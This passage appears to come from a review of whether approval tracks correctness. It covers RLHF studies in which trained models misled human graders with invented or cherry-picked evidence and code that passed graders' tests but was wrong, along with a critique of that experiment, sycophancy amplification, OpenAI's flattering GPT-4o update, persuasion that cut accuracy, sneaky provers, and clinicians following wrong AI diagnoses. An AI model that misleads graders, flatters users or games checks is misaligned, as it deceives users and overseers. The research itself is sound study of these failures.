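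Small changes in rank may mean little, with or without the adjustment. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a few votes could change which models ranked highest. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were more robust than Chatbot Arena's. Chatbot Arena, later known as LMArena, now reports a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position.

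The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, and their method cannot separate voters' preference for length from their preference for quality. Voters may also prefer a wrong answer for reasons other than length or formatting, such as a confident tone, which the 2024 adjustment did not include. A model's adjusted rank is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether its answers are correct.

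## Whether training on human approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct

Developers also use votes like those on Chatbot Arena to train models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores gives the chance that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. The first model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the reward model at this stage because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much.

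### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers want, such as correct answers. The human reward is the judgment of a person who has limited time and may miss mistakes. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training uses.

Training raises the proxy reward, and developers hope the human reward and correctness will rise with it, but sometimes they don't. In one earlier case, a model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality wrote summaries that people could barely read, so the problem was obvious to anyone who looked. The failure is more dangerous when the human reward also rises but correctness does not. Wen and colleagues expected this to happen because a reward model learns from people and can pick up their weaknesses. If raters fall for rhetorical arguments, the reward model will score such arguments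 highly, and a model that learns to write them will persuade people too.

In the earlier 100-answer example, graders accept 95 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, so correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance by 55 percentage points. Raising overall approval from 73 to 81 percent this way would require correcting 14 or 15 of the 40 wrong answers. The model could get the same increase by making its wrong answers convincing enough for graders to accept 60 percent of them. Correcting an answer would then raise its chance of acceptance by only 35 points, so training would reward correctness less.

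### An experiment with reading and programming

Wen and colleagues tested their prediction on two tasks with known correct answers. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer to each question. The researchers gave the model two options, that answer and the most popular wrong one. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem. The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

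For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about these passages, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, graders typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with the graders' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one grader and another, and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the graders' verdicts.

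The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 students as graders, then dismissed those who blindly agreed with the model, tested programs carelessly or submitted comments that looked like ChatGPT's, leaving the 35 readers and 10 students described earlier. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Grading errors, before and after | f, before and after |
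|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Approval and the false-acceptance rate, f, rose in all three settings.

These figures also let us estimate the change in t, the share of correct answers that graders accepted. If the share of correct answers, p, stays the same, the change in t is the change in approval minus the change in grading errors, divided by 2p. About half the reading answers were correct, so t rose by roughly 2 percentage points with the Chatbot Arena reward and fell by roughly 10 with the task-specific one. It hardly changed in programming. If graders had only become more lenient, t would have risen along with f, so they seem to have become worse at telling correct answers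 from wrong ones.

Error rates rose for most graders, so a few gullible ones could not have produced this result. The share was 71 percent with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the Chatbot Arena reward and 90 percent in programming, although the programming figure rests on only ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049). Graders also put in no less effort after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training).

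Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and had people grade the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and f rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. This suggests that the proxy rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the earlier increase in f. But the reading model's explanations remained unconvincing, because its training didn't reward good ones, and graders often said they were unsure.

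### How the wrong answers became harder to catch

The open-access question in the first section is one case where the trained model supported a wrong answer with apparent evidence. The model also invented evidence before training, but graders often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence fitted the claim better. The trained model also selected real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even graders who checked the quotations against the text.

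Its arguments also became more consistent. In one case, the original model started out defending option A but ended up arguing for B, and a grader noticed the contradiction. The trained model chose the same wrong answer but argued for it throughout.

The trained programming model often wrote wrong programs that passed all of a grader's own tests, usually three to five, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the grader approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 percent of the APPS tests, but marked the original model's program wrong, though it passed 58.3 percent. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and graders who could not follow the code relied more on their tests. Some graders looked first for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, but the trained model wrote fewer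 of those.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Their probe did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code under certain conditions.

### Faults in the experiment

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the reading experiment. They had planned to build on the original code, but noticed that their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model chose B for 88.5 percent of questions.

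The code turned out to cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 86 to 88 percent did not. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, so they could not check the argument against the story. Since the model being trained could seldom find the answer either, training could reward little except arguments that sounded right.

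This may also explain why the graders became so much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that guesses produces much the same kind of argument whether its guess is right or wrong.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and that human judges in earlier research had not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other information, which the reward models lacked. Wen and colleagues also argued that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies could not afford to train on very long ones. The passage is missing from the reward model's inputs listed in an appendix table of their paper, but readers would not have learned from the main text that the model was mostly guessing.

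Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

The critics attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test does not support this. When they cut the stories and withheld them from the reward model again, while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. The older model or the lack of reasoning before the answer must therefore have contributed to the original decline. The critics also define reward hacking as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy. This definition excludes a model that becomes more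 persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which was the main concern of Wen and colleagues.

Chandna and colleagues did not recruit human graders, so they could not show whether the repaired model's remaining errors had become more convincing. A model that is right 72 percent of the time can still have a higher f than it did when it was right half the time. The researchers also did not rerun the task-specific reading setting or the programming task.

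The programming result has a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that graders found hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the two easy tests measured part of what makes a program correct. Programming is therefore the stronger of the two demonstrations, even though the reward only imitated human grading and just ten students did the final grading.

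Together, the experiment and its critique show that approval can rise without an increase in correctness when neither the model nor the source of the reward can check the answer. They provide little evidence about how often this happens when both have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that these results show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

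### Agreement with mistaken users

Better evidence for this incentive comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training makes it more common. Their starting point is the usual training goal, which is to increase the reward without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is

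new probability ∝ original probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it 30 percent of the time. If every agreeing answer earns one point more than a correction, the trained model agrees 54 percent of the time when β is 1 and 76 percent when β is 2. If the original model agreed 1 percent of the time, a β of 1 would raise this to 2.7 percent. The increase in percentage points is therefore largest when the original model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user.

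The same mathematics applies to any feature of an answer, including a convincing argument for a false conclusion. Training makes a feature more common if the original model's answers that have it tend to earn a higher reward than those that don't, or more precisely, if they have a higher value of e^(βr) on average.

For weak training, Shapira and colleagues trace the reward difference back to the raters. The difference depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, so agreement can win most comparisons and still earn less reward. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten comparisons but the correction 99 percent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, and the reward model favours corrections. A few blatant falsehoods that almost everyone rejects can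 thus outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can match the raters' preferences exactly.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added false beliefs to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers generated several new answers to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

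Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example above, the penalty would be one point, and the model would keep agreeing 30 percent of the time. They did not test this version in training. Applying the penalty would also require developers to know that the user's belief is false, which is hard in the same cases where graders struggle.

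In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The company began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

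Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may reward a model for sharing it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works this way. The episode fits the conjecture but does not test it, because several things changed at once and OpenAI did not publish separate measurements of their effects. It also involved flattery and emotional validation more than errors in technical reasoning.

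### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on political persuasion have measured how accurate models' statements are as the models become more convincing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models tried to change people's opinions on political issues. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's belief. In later conversations, a language model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

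With two open-source Llama models, this selection moved opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.89 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. An AI system with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings of a sample had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

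The difference was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The two were about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed, and the result doesn't establish that human ratings were responsible.

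Falsehoods themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more convincing. The number of claims predicted persuasion much better than inaccuracy did. When told to focus on facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate was 62 percent rather than 78 percent. An answer like this would give a grader more claims to check and contain more errors. But the participants in these experiments were members of the public discussing political opinions, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes.

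*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured similar changes after RLHF. More than 80 percent of the trained model's responses received the top rating of 5, a 48 percent increase over the original model. In the Marketplace test, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Many of these answers would pass a check for false statements alone.

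### What ratings record

RLHF can go wrong even if raters don't consistently prefer persuasive answers, because their ratings may be unreliable. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in 50 online raters, who compared pairs of AI answers and explained their preferences. In four trials per rater, the explanation page showed the rejected answer and presented it as the rater's choice.

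The raters did not report 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none. One rater had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by the appearance of Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

The swaps happened after people had chosen, so the experiment does not show that their original choices were wrong. Ordinary training does not involve such swaps. Some raters may have noticed them and said nothing, since 40 percent later showed some awareness of the manipulation. Wu's result is more troubling for developers who ask raters to explain their choices in writing and treat a sensible explanation as proof of careful judgement.

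In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on human preferences after reversing some of them at random. Reversing 10 percent lowered one model's accuracy at predicting preferences by 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy might not notice the damage. When half the preferences were reversed, leaving no usable signal, that model's scores correlated more strongly with answer length than before. When such a model was used to choose among answers, a reward model trained on the original preferences scored the chosen answers no higher than randomly chosen ones. The damaged model's own scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased.

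Inconsistent raters can also push the results in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent raters from two data sets changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. These were judgements about values, on which people may have no settled opinion. When questions have a correct answer, developers can at least compare ratings with reference labels before training on them.

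### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can reward correctness directly where an answer key exists, but the resulting explanations may be hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

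Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve legibility by training a second, much smaller model as a verifier. The solver, called the prover, plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, and as the sneaky prover, it earns one for wrong solutions rated the same way. The researchers then train the verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, train the provers again, and repeat.

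The theoretical aim is a helpful prover that always gives correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. In the terms used for graders, t would be 100 percent and f would be zero. Neither models nor people can meet this standard, so Kirchner and colleagues settled for an approximation.

The contractors became better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax.

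Meanwhile, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people judged its solutions less accurately. The evidence for this drop in accuracy is a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If the finding is right, the method also produces hard-to-spot errors that could be useful for training graders.

The researchers also trained new provers with the verifier's score as the only reward, which is the closest parallel to training on human approval. They counted this as a successful attack on the verifier if the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until round 4. After the first round of training, no attack on verifiers ten times that size succeeded within the time allowed. Training against deliberate deception therefore made approval a safer target, but the verifier's size also mattered. Very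 small verifiers made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

This work relied on known answers and problems that a person could judge in 45 seconds. Kirchner and colleagues leave training without known answers to future work, so the method does not yet extend to research proofs or difficult diagnoses, where developers most need experts.

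*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only for correctness, and then a translator is trained to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. The translator must also be faithful to the original solution, because replacing a faulty step with a plausible one would make a wrong answer harder to catch.

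## Clinicians and teachers given wrong AI recommendations

The graders in the training experiments only had to decide whether to accept an answer. A doctor who consults an AI system must also decide how to treat the patient, and usually already has an opinion about the case. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. Experiments with wrong recommendations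 mostly measure errors of commission, which are the closest equivalent to accepting a wrong answer.

### Comparing advised and unaided judgement

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of patients whose diagnoses the researchers know. Clinicians judge some cases alone and others with AI advice, some of which is wrong. Researchers measure the harm done by wrong advice by subtracting clinicians' accuracy with it from their accuracy without advice. Some experiments also vary whether the advice comes with an explanation.

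Doctors and AI systems often make the same mistakes, so it matters how often doctors make an error without seeing the AI's suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain talked to simulated patients in 260 voice consultations. An assistant built on GPT-4o produced diagnoses from each conversation, but the doctors could see them in just 140 of the consultations. When a visible suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases, or 57 percent. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 cases, or 40 percent.

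The 57 percent includes many errors that the doctors would have made without the assistant. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −3 to 37, so the study does not establish that seeing a wrong suggestion had any effect. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### A biased model with image explanations

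*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is unreliable. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

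Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

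Unaided accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Predictions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have done nothing or helped moderately, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave a loss of about 4 points.

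These results also show how much biased advice would cancel the benefit of the standard model. If a share w of the predictions were biased, the average change in accuracy without explanations would be 2.9(1 − w) − 11.3w, which is negative when w exceeds about 20 percent. With explanations, the threshold is about 33 percent. Both thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates are imprecise.

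Smaller studies of image explanations have also found little clear benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the image areas behind the prediction. Accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a test of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. Wrong predictions lowered users' confidence slightly more when an explanation came with them, but the standard errors were too large to rule out chance.

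### Errors in a language model's diagnosis

Language models give reasons in words, which doctors can compare with what they know, whereas a highlighted area on an X-ray leaves doctors to work out why it matters. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, that tested whether doctors catch errors in a language model's advice. The 44 participants practised in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

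Participants had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. One group received recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors who did not know each participant's group scored the reasoning, including the evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the averages cover all six cases and the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those three was about 28 points.

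The scores for the doctors' preferred diagnosis were 90.5 and 76.1 percent. A reasonable alternative earned half marks, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, so these scores are not the percentage of diagnoses that were correct.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the difference in scores could come from correct advice helping doctors, wrong advice harming them, or both. Suppose doctors score 85 percent on a case with correct advice and 57 percent with wrong advice. If they would have scored 70 percent alone, the wrong advice lowered their score by 13 points. If they would have scored 57 percent alone, the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole 28-point difference comes from the correct advice. The abstract attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but the trial's design cannot separate these possibilities.

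A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating came from the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

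The traffic light gave doctors a second opinion on each case, whereas an explanation usually comes from the model that made the mistake. But the trial tested both cues together, so it does not show how much the light contributed. The method may also work less well for errors that arise naturally, because different models may make the same ones.

### Reasoning shown step by step

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and three received diagnoses from GPT-4 with its errors left in. Of these three, one group saw little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications,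 and one saw step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone (95 percent interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

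Part of the improvement may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. The researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where its diagnoses and explanations were correct in every format or wrong in every format, and the step-by-step format then had no significant advantage. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. A statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format.

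How often the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses is a stronger reason for doubt. Where the table shows a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct. The figures for the list refer to its first diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4 correct | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
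| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they came with step-by-step reasoning as when they came with hardly any explanation. They followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning, which may therefore have made good advice more convincing without making bad advice easier to spot. The comparison is uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step format and five in the plain one.

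The list produced far more agreement with wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering others. But the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and some of these mistakes may have been more tempting. The study does not report how often unaided radiologists made the same mistakes.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, measured the effect of AI-suggested diagnoses separately from the effect of the reasoning behind them. At a hospital in Chengdu, 28 physicians each considered five patients with rare blood diseases. They diagnosed each patient first without AI, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and again after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions improved the scores of less experienced doctors,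 but the reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

Yu and colleagues call an AI response biased when it leaves out the correct diagnosis. After a biased response, the odds that a doctor's answer would stay the same or get worse were 46 times as high as after other responses, and 54 times as high once the doctor had read the reasoning.

These large ratios do not show how often the model's responses led doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis, because the analysis combines unchanged answers with worse ones. A doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis has little reason to improve after seeing ten more wrong ones. The ratios are also very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 5,868 for the first. Doctors rated the biased responses less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings are not evidence that anyone had noticed the error.

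### Why an explanation may not expose the error

An explanation exposes an error only if it contains some sign of the error and the reader checks that part and recognises what is wrong. An explanation can lack any such sign even if every statement in it is true.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses pneumonia in a breathless patient and cites crackling sounds in the lungs and a shadow on the X-ray. The doctor checks and finds both, but heart failure can also cause them. Under Bayes' rule, a finding multiplies the odds of pneumonia against heart failure by how common it is in pneumonia divided by how common it is in heart failure. If the crackles and the shadow are equally common in both conditions, that ratio is 1, so finding them doesn't change the odds.

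If the patient also has swollen legs, which are five times as common in heart failure as in pneumonia, the odds of pneumonia fall to 1 to 5, a probability of 17 percent. If the explanation omits the swelling, a doctor could verify every line without getting closer to the error. Each confirmed finding may even make the diagnosis seem more secure. To find the mistake, the doctor has to go back to the patient and look for evidence the explanation left out. The trained reading model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues created the same difficulty when it selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

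The explanations from the biased model tested by Jabbour and colleagues did contain a clue, because they pointed to bone density. Clinicians still had to realise that bone density was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and make their own diagnosis from the remaining evidence. The accuracy figures do not show which of these steps they got wrong.

Checking also takes time. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations in the radiology study averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for its plain answers. Suppose a full check takes five minutes, the model is right 80 percent of the time, and a check finds half of its errors. A doctor would then find an average of one error per 50 minutes of checking. Under time pressure, many doctors would reasonably spend that time on something else.

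*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

A doctor who rejects a wrong AI diagnosis still has to find the right one. In the radiology study, 80 of every 100 step-by-step diagnoses were correct. The radiologists rejected about 14 of the 20 wrong ones and five to seven of the correct ones. If they had replaced all 14 with correct diagnoses, they would have been more accurate than GPT-4, but Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group. At least six or seven of the 14 rejections must therefore have led to another wrong diagnosis.

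### Too much deference and too little

How far a doctor should defer to an AI system depends on how reliable the system is and what the doctor already knows. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30 percent chance of having a disease, and the system's diagnosis is positive. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the disease is present, and its errors are independent of the doctor's, the probability of disease rises to 79 percent (odds of 3/7 × 9). If the system is right only 60 percent of the time, the probability rises to 39 percent (odds of 3/7 × 1.5).

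A doctor who stayed at 45 percent after seeing the first system's recommendation would be giving it too little weight, and one who moved to 70 percent after seeing the second's would be giving it too much. If the same features of a case tend to cause both the doctor and the system to make mistakes, the system's recommendation deserves less weight than this calculation gives it.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence that doctors can fail to benefit from a capable system. In that trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4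 and 74 percent without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Underweighting is only one possible explanation. These physicians had access to a chatbot, not a ready-made recommendation, so some may have asked it unhelpful questions or consulted it too late to change their thinking.

Deferring too little does the most harm when the system is much more accurate than the person, and deferring too much when the system is wrong on cases the person would have got right. The Spanish consultations fit this pattern. In the hardest quarter of cases, doctors with the assistant were 44 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their three answers, but in the easiest quarter they were 8 points less likely.

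But Cusacovich and colleagues classified cases by how well the unaided doctors did on them. If those doctors happened to do well on a case, it counted as easy, and results with the assistant would probably look worse by comparison even if the assistant had no effect. The same problem exaggerates the assistant's benefit in hard cases.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that inexperienced clinicians and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. However, *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography study in which even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

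Teachers who review marks proposed by an AI system also have to decide whether to accept them. Suppose an essay deserves 15 marks, the system gives it 10, and a teacher raises this to 12. The teacher has corrected part of the error but left the pupil three marks short. To find out whether teachers defer to a mark because it comes from an AI system, researchers would have to show the same mark to other teachers who believed a person had given it.

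A general warning to trust AI less could help people who defer too much, but it would also make them reject more correct advice. People who already defer too little would do worse. Information about each case is more useful if it helps users tell good recommendations from bad ones, as the traffic light in the follow-up trial was meant to do.

### From vignettes to practice

In vignette studies, researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. Half of the cases in Qazi's trial contained errors, and half of the AI predictions in the study by Jabbour and colleagues came from the biased model. Participants who see this many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A doctor whose system has been right for months may check its advice less, and so miss a larger share of its rarer mistakes. The overall harm in practice could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiments.

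A vignette also supplies most of the relevant facts in a few lines. In a clinic, a doctor has to find them by questioning and examining the patient, and wrong advice might influence which tests the doctor orders. But the doctor may also discover a mistake later, because test results contradict the diagnosis, a colleague questions it, or the patient returns when the treatment has not worked. An experiment that ends when the participant submits a diagnosis can't measure how often doctors recover from mistakes in these ways.

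In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers focus too much on trust, reliance and performance at the AI's own task. These measures don't always show whether a system is useful to clinicians. For instance, a doctor might reject an AI system's diagnosis but order a helpful test because of something in its explanation. A study that counted only how often doctors agreed with the AI would record no benefit.

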